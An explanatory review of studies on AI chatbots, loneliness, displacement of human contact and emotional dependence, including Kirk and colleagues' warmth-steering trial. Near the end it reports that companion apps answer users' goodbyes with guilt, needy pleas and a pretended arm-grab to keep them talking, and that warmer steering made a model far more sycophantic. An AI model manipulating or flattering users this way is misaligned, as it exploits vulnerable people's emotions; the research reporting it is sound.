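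The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and again after two weeks. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The earlier difference could mean that Replika encouraged people to seek company or reminded them of what they lacked.

Guingrich and Graziano also measured anthropomorphism by asking participants to what extent they thought Replika could feel, plan and be conscious. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human-like reported that it had a greater effect on their social lives (0.52). Initial loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism, so wanting contact, rather than lacking it, seems to make people see a mind in the program.

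The researchers say the pattern may be cause for concern, because more people now want social connection. But the participants who anthropomorphized Replika most were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, though their answers on the social health questionnaire were no better or worse than other people's. They may have felt a benefit the questionnaire missed, or they may have liked Replika and rated everything about it generously. The trial can't show that seeing Replika as human-like changed anything, because nobody randomly assigned people to see it that way.

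Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued playing, while 22% of the Replika users had continued chatting. Most people asked to try an AI companion evidently did not find it hard to give up. People who choose to download one may respond differently, both in how attached they become and in how much comfort they get.

### Did talking aloud help?

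The March 2025 version of the trial by Fang and colleagues seemed to show that the way people talk to a chatbot affects how lonely they feel. The trial's nine conditions combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic. After four weeks, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users (β = −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one) and were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These advantages faded among people who used it for longer each day.

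The team changed its conclusion in a later version of the paper. The abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The later interpretation should take precedence because it is the same team's revised account of the same trial, and the benefit reported earlier depended on a questionable adjustment. People talked to the voice versions for longer, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 with text. The March analysis adjusted for this, so in effect it compared voice users with text users who spent the same time on the chatbot.

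Suppose one participant types to the chatbot for six minutes a day and another talks to its expressive voice for six minutes. That is about normal for someone using the expressive voice but a lot for someone typing. If unusually heavy users are lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a breakup, the person typing is more likely to be one of them. The voice version would then appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

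The small rise in loneliness among people assigned personal topics came from the same adjusted analysis, so the later conclusion overrides that finding too. The rise is no longer good evidence that discussing personal matters with a chatbot makes people lonelier.

The revised result still doesn't prove that voice and text have identical effects. The trial could have missed a small difference, and participants used ChatGPT for only five or six minutes a day, compared with Ruth's forty. The link with heavier use is still only a correlation. Because the trial had no group who didn't use a chatbot, it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely.

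### A month compared with ordinary life

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the other half. They also ate dinner alone more often.

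Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that, in a sample of 12,365 people, participants found the conversations pleasant. But as in Li's trial, enjoying a chat was a poor predictor of how lonely someone would be weeks later.

This trial is the best evidence so far that regular personal chats can make people lonelier, but it doesn't show that they make people much lonelier. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations if about 4,000 people finished in each group. That is far below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small difference.

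Guingrich and Graziano's trial was also small enough that it could easily have missed a small rise in loneliness, so its result can be consistent with the others. Li's team found that loneliness fell by 2% both in students who used Sam and in those who kept the journal. But they had no group who did neither, so they couldn't tell whether students would have become less lonely anyway as they settled in.

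Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to AI may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, the instruction to discuss something personal every day could be partly responsible. Writing about the same problems in a diary might do similar harm, but the trial had no diary group. Being asked to confide in a machine every day may also remind people that they have nobody else to confide in.

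Brooding probably doesn't fully explain AI's effect on loneliness. Zhao and colleagues had regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, although most participants had mainly used AI for practical tasks. A month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, which included conversations about personal matters, found no clear benefit to psychological or social health.

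## Does AI use take the place of time with other people?

AI use does replace some time with other people, even for those who use it mostly for work. In the best experiment so far, ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks had more in-person contact and felt slightly less lonely than users who gave them up for a day. But lonely people also seek out chatbots, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't by itself show that AI use reduces contact with other people.

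### Rival explanations

Displacement means giving AI time or attention that would otherwise have gone to other people. Ruth's forty minutes with ChatGPT on Saturday may have displaced a call to a friend, but if her friends were all asleep, she might just have lain awake instead. Her question on Wednesday about her boyfriend's message took a minute, but it may have displaced a longer conversation with a friend, who would probably have asked how she was and told her some news.

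AI use may take the place of time with other people, but the main alternative explanation is that people who lack company turn to AI to make up for it. Both could be true, and they could reinforce each other. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot might then call friends less and become lonelier. AI could also free up time for other people by helping someone finish work early.

| Explanation | What should happen over time | What should happen if people stop using AI |
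|---|---|---|
| AI displaces people | AI use rises, then contact falls | Contact rises |
| Lonely people seek out AI | Contact falls, then AI use rises | Contact stays the same |
| Each feeds the other | Either change can come first | Contact rises |
| AI frees time for people | AI use rises, then contact rises | Contact falls |

A one-time survey can't separate the first three explanations, because all of them predict that heavy users will have less contact with other people. Long-term trends don't settle it either, because conversation was already declining before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of 22 studies in which participants wore audio recorders. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year.

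AI can also lead people to have conversations they might not otherwise have had. The same article describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, who asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial with first-year students, thinks AI mainly helped people work out how to begin.

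### Who uses a chatbot for company?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

The researchers asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to about private matters. People with fewer of these confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to confide in them. This supports the idea that people use AI to make up for missing company, but the link was weak. The coefficient was −0.03, which appears to mean that with each standard deviation fewer confidants, the share of people seeking companionship was about three percentage points higher. People with few confidants did not use chatbots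 more intensively overall.

Those who mainly wanted companionship scored lower on well-being, by what appears to be about half a point on a seven-point scale. Yet across all users, people who used chatbots more intensively scored higher. (The intensity scale covers pride in using chatbots and their place in a daily routine as well as time.) Zhang and colleagues report that intensive use widened the gap between companionship users and others. Their coefficients show how well-being differed for each extra standard deviation of intensity:

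- people with another main purpose: 0.30 higher
- people who mainly wanted companionship: 0.30 − 0.31 = 0.01 lower

So well-being was about the same in light and heavy companionship users, and the gap between them and the other group widened with heavier use because heavy users in the other group scored higher. The result for self-disclosure is more worrying, because among people who mainly wanted companionship, well-being was 0.30 lower for each extra standard deviation of willingness to confide (0.08 − 0.38). Neither pattern was statistically significant when the team identified companionship use from people's own descriptions instead of their stated main purpose.

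Confiding in a chatbot may leave people worse off, but people in distress also have more to confide. In chat histories that 237 participants shared, 61% of the more revealing conversations were about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Some users described mental health problems that went back to childhood trauma, so chatbot use did not cause them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) overstates this evidence. A single survey can't show that anything got worse. The study also found no sign that companionship use was more strongly linked to low well-being in people with few confidants.

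Heavier overall chatbot use was associated with higher well-being, most clearly among people with small social networks (0.36 per standard deviation, compared with 0.14 for those with large ones). A hopeful interpretation is that chatbots help people with few friends most. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The survey results are consistent with both interpretations.

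### Following people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people repeatedly to see whether changes in their use of AI for companionship came before or after changes in loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys spaced four months apart, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

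Suppose Ruth seldom talked to a chatbot socially in January but did so every week by May. Researchers can check whether she feels more isolated in September than her earlier answers would predict. They can also check whether people who became more isolated by May were using chatbots more in September. Studying changes helps rule out fixed differences between people as the explanation. Shy people may always be lonelier and use chatbots more, but that alone wouldn't explain why a rise in one would follow a rise in the other.

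Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months, the influence seemed to run both ways. More isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not become significantly less connected.

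Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to change. A question about recent isolation can reflect a few bad months. That explanation is plausible, but the result could also be due to chance. A single question gives noisier answers than a longer scale, and testing several links makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions from it.

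To check for outside causes, the researchers also asked about major events such as moving, a breakup or becoming a parent. These events did not predict more chatbot use, so a breakup is a less likely explanation for the pattern. However, a list of events would not include a friendship that slowly fades or depression that develops gradually.

The study gives moderate support to the idea that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. It provides less evidence on whether chatbot use replaces time with other people, because people can feel more isolated without spending less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, found that users of sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social interactions but spent no less time socializing.

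### In-person contact among Character.AI users

The follow-up study *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and, about a year later, surveyed 439 of them again. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The results were similar for companionship use and self-disclosure.

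To estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being runs through in-person contact, researchers multiply the two steps:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would therefore have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact, which is a very small difference. According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links with well-being, but by these estimates it accounts for roughly a quarter of the link. The unexplained part was larger, at −0.06. It was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074), but that does not show it is zero.

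The team asked about in-person time only at the follow-up, with one question about the past week, so the study can show that heavy users had less contact but not that their contact had fallen. The result would look the same if heavy users had started the year with few friends. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. Well-being was linked to chatbot use at the follow-up, but the team measured both in the same survey, so the year between surveys does little to establish which came first.

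Dropout is another problem, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of this loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site where the team recruited them. The returning group was also skewed, because heavy users and people with high well-being were less likely to return, while single people were more likely to.

If the people who didn't return for the second survey included many heavy Character.AI users who were doing well, the results would make heavy users look worse off than they are. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results using what they knew about who returned, but acknowledge that this can't correct for differences they didn't measure. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. The first average includes hundreds of people who are missing from the second, so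 the drop doesn't measure the effect of a year with a chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment keeps differences between people who choose to use AI and those who don't from biasing the comparison. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues took ChatGPT away from people who already used it. Regular users have had time to build habits around it, whereas in most trials people start using a chatbot when the trial begins. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that the team also wanted to study the mundane tasks that make up most AI use. Of the 625 participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

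Between May and July 2026, the team randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. Asking everyone to stop for some period made the purpose of the study harder to guess. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Participants answered short daily surveys about their mood, work and social contact, and longer surveys at intervals.

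The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
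| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The fall in loneliness is small, about 0.08 points on a four-point scale if scores varied as much as they did in the trial by Fang and colleagues. The estimate is also imprecise, since the *p*-value implies a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. The estimate two weeks later is larger but has an even wider range, so it is evidence that the difference lasted but not that it grew.

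The average increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, although Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the break significantly increased it. The gap between the groups did grow significantly over the two weeks. The evidence for an increase in the number of interactions is stronger.

These results are evidence against the idea that AI mainly frees time for friends. If it did, people who had to stop using it should have worked longer or spent less time with others, and neither happened. Lonely people seeking out AI also can't be the whole explanation, because the people who had to stop were chosen at random.

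The break did not significantly improve people's mood or general well-being. An extra conversation with a colleague may make someone feel a little less alone without making them noticeably happier.

### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues think AI assistants displace people partly by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. Even asking a sister for a recipe or a colleague for ideas gives two people a reason to talk. If ChatGPT had been blocked on Wednesday, Ruth might have sent her boyfriend's message to a friend, and the friend might have suggested a drink. Jake Clay's friends now text him less often for help with messages. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about companion chatbots, that when someone turns to AI instead of a friend, the friend loses a conversation too.

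When the team asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and about the same share described little or no change. Some 19% said they had sought more interaction, for example by staying in conversations longer. Only 8%, or roughly 20 people, explicitly mentioned turning to others for something they would normally have asked AI. Slightly more mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and others felt more present in conversations.

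People did ask each other instead, but the answers don't show that this was the main reason for the change. A break from any absorbing technology might have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who gave up social media spent more time on offline social activities. A useful comparison would be a group who gave up something else they used every day, such as a news app.

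After people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer, but it did not fall more among those who had used it for more minutes a day. If AI displaced people only by taking up time, heavy daily users should have benefited most from stopping. The result fits better with people gradually changing whom they think to ask. It could also reflect other differences between early and late adopters, because the researchers could not randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT.

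Zhao and colleagues also tested whether social changes in the first week could explain lower loneliness at the end. More time socialising and greater satisfaction with it both seemed to contribute. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to socialise more, and someone who already feels less lonely may find it easier to accept an invitation.

### How much weight the break can bear

Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness and social contact, so people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable and remembered the period that way. Self-reports may also have been biased in the follow-up. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI considerably less than the others (β = −0.43), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in number of messages or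 time spent.

That mismatch has innocent explanations too. The records covered only ChatGPT and came only from people willing to share them, and their estimates were imprecise. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be careful with the other self-reports, including the one about loneliness.

People could also earn much more for completing two weeks ($80) than for completing one day ($5.71). The larger sum might have cheered people up a little, though mood did not change significantly. It probably also kept people in the study, since 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If sociable people in the one-day group were too busy to continue, their absence would make the longer break look better than it was. In its main analysis, the team assumed that the measured variables accounted for such differences.

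Zhao and colleagues had published a plan to compare the groups only at the end, but they instead analysed all the surveys together. They report that the planned kind of analysis gave effects of similar size and direction. Dolan notes that Zhao's team designed the study to detect a difference of 0.30, three times the one they found for loneliness. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it finds, its estimate can easily be too high or too low.

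Other features of the study would tend to hide an effect. About one in five people who finished the two-week condition broke the rule at some point, and the one-day group also had a short break. OpenAI funded participants' compensation but had no role in the design or analysis, and it would have benefited commercially from the opposite result.

Everyone in the experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably left out the people most attached to it. The experiment also can't show how a break would affect people who use a chatbot because they have nobody to ask. They might just have less conversation for two weeks.

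The French trial by Fréget and colleagues added daily AI conversations instead of taking AI away. People asked to have these conversations ate dinner alone more often, which also suggests that AI use displaces some time with other people.

### When one partner has a companion chatbot

People with partners also use companion chatbots. About 59% of the Character.AI users in the first survey of *Living with AI Companions* were in a romantic relationship. In the other Character.AI paper, single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

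The largest study of couples is *Secret Soulmates*, the survey in which 15% of young adults with partners said they regularly talked to a simulated partner. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) compare this with a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Gallup's result makes the 15% a little more believable, although its survey also included people without partners.

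More than half of the regular users had not fully told their partner about their AI use. In 30% of cases the partner knew nothing about it, and 69% of users said it was important that their partner not learn the full extent. Willoughby told Deseret News (2026) that users tend not to think of their use as cheating, but would not want their partner to read the conversations.

Users gave reasons similar to those people give for confiding in AI more generally. About two-thirds found it easier to talk about their feelings with the chatbot than with real people, and half wished their partner behaved more like it. It is hard for a partner to match a chatbot, which never gets tired or needs comforting.

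People with AI romantic companions also reported less stable relationships, a higher risk of breaking up and poorer communication with their partners. One heading in the report says that secret soulmates "decrease" stability, but the report acknowledges below it that a single survey can't show which causes the other. Unhappy partners may look for comfort from a companion, or people who get comfort from a companion may put less effort into their relationship. Someone already withdrawing from the relationship might also both use a companion and expect a breakup. The report's causal language deserves particular caution because its two sponsors promote marriage and family life, and it calls AI companionship "counterfeit" before presenting any results.

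*The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction* (Hakala, 2026), a master's thesis by one of the report's co-authors, reaches a less one-sided conclusion, that romantic AI use sustains young adults' satisfaction with their human relationship but makes that relationship less stable. Both could be true if a user who gets attention from a chatbot complains less about a distant partner but also has less reason to stay.

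In public posts, some people describe benefits from AI relationships and others describe harm. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI romance, found that about 200 posts, 6% of the total, were plainly affectionate. Some of these users linked the relationship to coping with loneliness or earlier trauma. Other people described trouble with human partners and friends. Such posts can't show how common either experience is.

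None of these studies establishes that a companion chatbot takes time away from a partner. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, randomly assigning users with partners to a long or short break from the chatbot and then asking both partners how much time they had spent together. Recruiting couples would be difficult, because an invitation to the study could reveal the chatbot use to a partner who didn't know about it.

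## How does emotional dependence on an AI form?

Emotional dependence can form when people keep wanting an AI's company even though they enjoy it less. In a four-week British trial, this pattern was somewhat more common with chatbots that acted as if they wanted a bond with the user than with colder ones. The trial measured early signs, such as sadness when a week's conversations ended, so it can't show how many people would become dependent.

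### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together. If Ruth stopped enjoying a television series, she would normally stop watching it. But research on gambling, food and drugs has found that the urge can persist while the pleasure fades. Dependence can then develop because falling enjoyment no longer limits the habit.

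Suppose Ruth's late-night conversations with ChatGPT become weekly. In the first month she looks forward to them. By the third month she enjoys them less, finding the replies predictable and feeling no better afterwards. Yet she wants the conversations more than before, and is uneasy on any night when the service is down.

Fading pleasure isn't a bad sign in itself. The excitement of a new marriage also fades, while the couple grow more attached and come to rely on each other for good reasons. Researchers therefore also need to measure whether people benefit from what they want.

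### Setting a chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured liking, wanting and benefit in the same people. They studied relationship-seeking AI, which shows personality and feeling and acts as if it wants a bond with the user. It might joke, claim to have had its own experiences, or gradually share "secrets".

The team controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add partway through:

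steered numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

The team built the vector from more than 15,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. Software adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. The multiplier λ (lambda) controls how warm or cold the model's replies are. The trial used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). At 0, the underlying model, Llama 3.1, behaved as usual.

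Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a chatbot to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a change in manner, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered chatbots shifted by less than 0.25 points.

Turning the warmth dial from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects of the warmer versions may therefore come from their agreeing with users more.

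### Four weeks of conversations

Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 adults in their main trial to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. They randomly assigned each participant a type of topic (personal matters or UK policy) and an AI with a set level of warmth, with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 adults had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

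The table compares the two warmer settings with the two colder ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warmer minus colder | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the lead |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with more warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with more warmth |
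| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for the start |

The warmer chatbots' lead in engagement shrank because people tired of them and also grew to like the colder ones. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19.

Kirk and colleagues measured this sadness, which they call separation distress, with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Separation distress should appear then, but some people may simply have been sorry to finish a paid study, which 93% of participants enjoyed. That would not easily explain why sadness rose faster among people randomly assigned to warmer versions, since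 the study ended for everyone, but the evidence for that faster rise is fairly weak (*p* = 0.045).

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth setting, around +0.5, and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. Ordinary chatbots may already be close to the peak. The team had a language model rate the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as a setting of 0.28.

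The warmer versions slightly improved people's mood just after a chat, but this benefit shrank over the month. Their estimated effect on emotional health, a combined measure of well-being, anxiety and depression, was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small benefit is unlikely. The effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was also close to zero.

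In these comparisons, a warm AI was no better for people than a cold one, but we can't tell from them whether either was better than no AI. The single-session group comes closest to a no-AI comparison, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

The averages could hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell. They measured liking by combining the ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by the weekly sadness rating.

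| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, liking the AI and wanting it changed in the same direction. Another 13.8% liked it more without wanting it more, which the researchers describe as healthy satisfaction. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers see as a sign of dependence forming.

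The 23% is easy to misread as a rate of dependence. The classification uses only the direction of change, so a person whose sadness rose from 5 to 7 out of 100 would count. Some people would also land in this group even if liking and wanting had nothing to do with each other. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%, so with no connection between them the expected share would be:

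0.411 × 0.682 ≈ 28%

The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting did not diverge unusually often across the whole sample. The better evidence is that the pattern was more common among people randomly assigned a warmer AI.

Kirk and colleagues express that difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. Here it is how many people would have to use a warmer AI instead of a colder one for one more person to show the pattern. The calculation starts from an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds of showing the pattern were 1.28 times as high with the warmer versions. A baseline of about 21% for the colder versions fits the published result:

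- odds with a colder AI: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266
- odds with a warmer AI: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- risk with a warmer AI: 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 25.4%
- number needed to harm: 1 ÷ (0.254 − 0.210) ≈ 23

People who discussed personal matters with a warmer AI differed more from people who discussed policy with a colder one. The odds ratio was 1.70, and a baseline of about 18% fits this comparison:

- odds with a colder AI and policy topics: 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.220
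- odds with a warmer AI and personal topics: 0.220 × 1.70 = 0.373
- risk with a warmer AI and personal topics: 0.373 ÷ 1.373 = 27.2%
- number needed to harm: 1 ÷ (0.272 − 0.180) ≈ 11

Both numbers are imprecise. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Judging by the *p*-values, the 23 could plausibly be as low as 11 or so large that warmth makes almost no difference. The evidence for the other number, 11, is stronger, and its plausible range is roughly 6 to 37. "Harm" is also a strong word for a pattern in two sets of ratings, since the trial found no matching decline in health.

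### What a goodbye can show

Kirk and colleagues also wanted evidence that didn't depend on questionnaires. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose to do it. These participants had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who finished immediately (65.6 against 35.9).

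The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye to a chatbot they had first used less than an hour earlier. Politeness or curiosity could therefore explain much of the 44% who said goodbye after a month, though probably not all of the increase.

People with warmer versions of the AI were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with colder ones, because the rate was also high at the coldest setting. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings, so saying goodbye doesn't always express affection.

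### Availability and emotional topics

People may become dependent on a chatbot because it is always available, but there is little direct evidence for this. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often need support late at night or just after an argument, when friends may be asleep or busy. Each good experience could then make the chatbot the easier choice next time. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it before bed. Kirk and colleagues gave all participants the same scheduled sessions, so their trial can't show the effect of round-the-clock access.

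Shi and colleagues also argue that many people come across emotional support from AI while using it for something else. Ruth's use of ChatGPT could have developed this way, from the apology on Monday to the forty minutes about her mother on Saturday.

There is better evidence that emotional topics increase reliance. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because one of the questions was whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, and those who discussed policy had less reason to wish for that.

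Shi and colleagues report a similar shift in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Participants said at the start and end whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while preferences barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. But the trial's revised analysis found no significant effect of topic on its main outcomes, including emotional dependence. Using ChatGPT for five minutes a day may have made people more open to confiding in AI without making them emotionally dependent on it.

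For a few people, confiding in a chatbot may lead to a more intense attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a woman who discussed her boyfriend with Gackt, a chatbot character, and later told it, "Let's date instead". She also wrote that she felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI". She came to rely on the chatbot more while feeling bad about it, though one case can't show how often this happens.

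### Memory and voice

Memory had mostly no effect in the British trial, although it might be expected to strengthen attachment because a chatbot that asks about last week's job interview appears to care. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit memory in emotional conversations for this reason. Participants in the trial noticed the memory, rating how well the AI remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with it and 33.0 without. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points, but did not make it more likeable or engaging.

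One possible reason is that people can mistake warmth for memory. Even among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, the warmer versions seemed about 13 points more personalised. So far, the evidence gives more reason to worry about a chatbot's manner than its memory, though memory may matter more over a year, when the chatbot has a long shared history to draw on.

In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who already trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it became more dependent, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026). Voice had no significant effect in the trial's revised results.

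### Replies that discourage leaving

Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps 200 times each by having a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellness chatbot called Flourish, never used such pressure.

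The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly assigned which reply each person received.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
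| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained it when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. In conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. This is a small example of people continuing something without enjoying it.

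Staying for another minute or so falls well short of dependence. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using an app altogether, particularly when the language was needy or coercive, so they could reduce use in the long run. The tests don't show that companies wrote these replies deliberately. A language model playing a devoted character may produce clingy lines because fictional characters say such things. Flourish shows that companies can prevent such replies, whatever the cause.

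### What attachment theory adds

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and the people who care for them. It proposes that distress activates an inborn system that makes people seek someone who offers safety. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, an essay by Julian De Freitas, applies the theory to chatbots using its four established signs of attachment:

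- wanting to stay close to the other party
- distress at being separated from them
- turning to them for comfort
- feeling secure enough, because of them, to explore and act independently

The essay argues that companion chatbots produce all four especially strongly because they are always available, seem to understand and rarely judge. In one survey it cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships. The two groups are different people, so the difference could come from the product or from people who wanted closeness choosing Replika.

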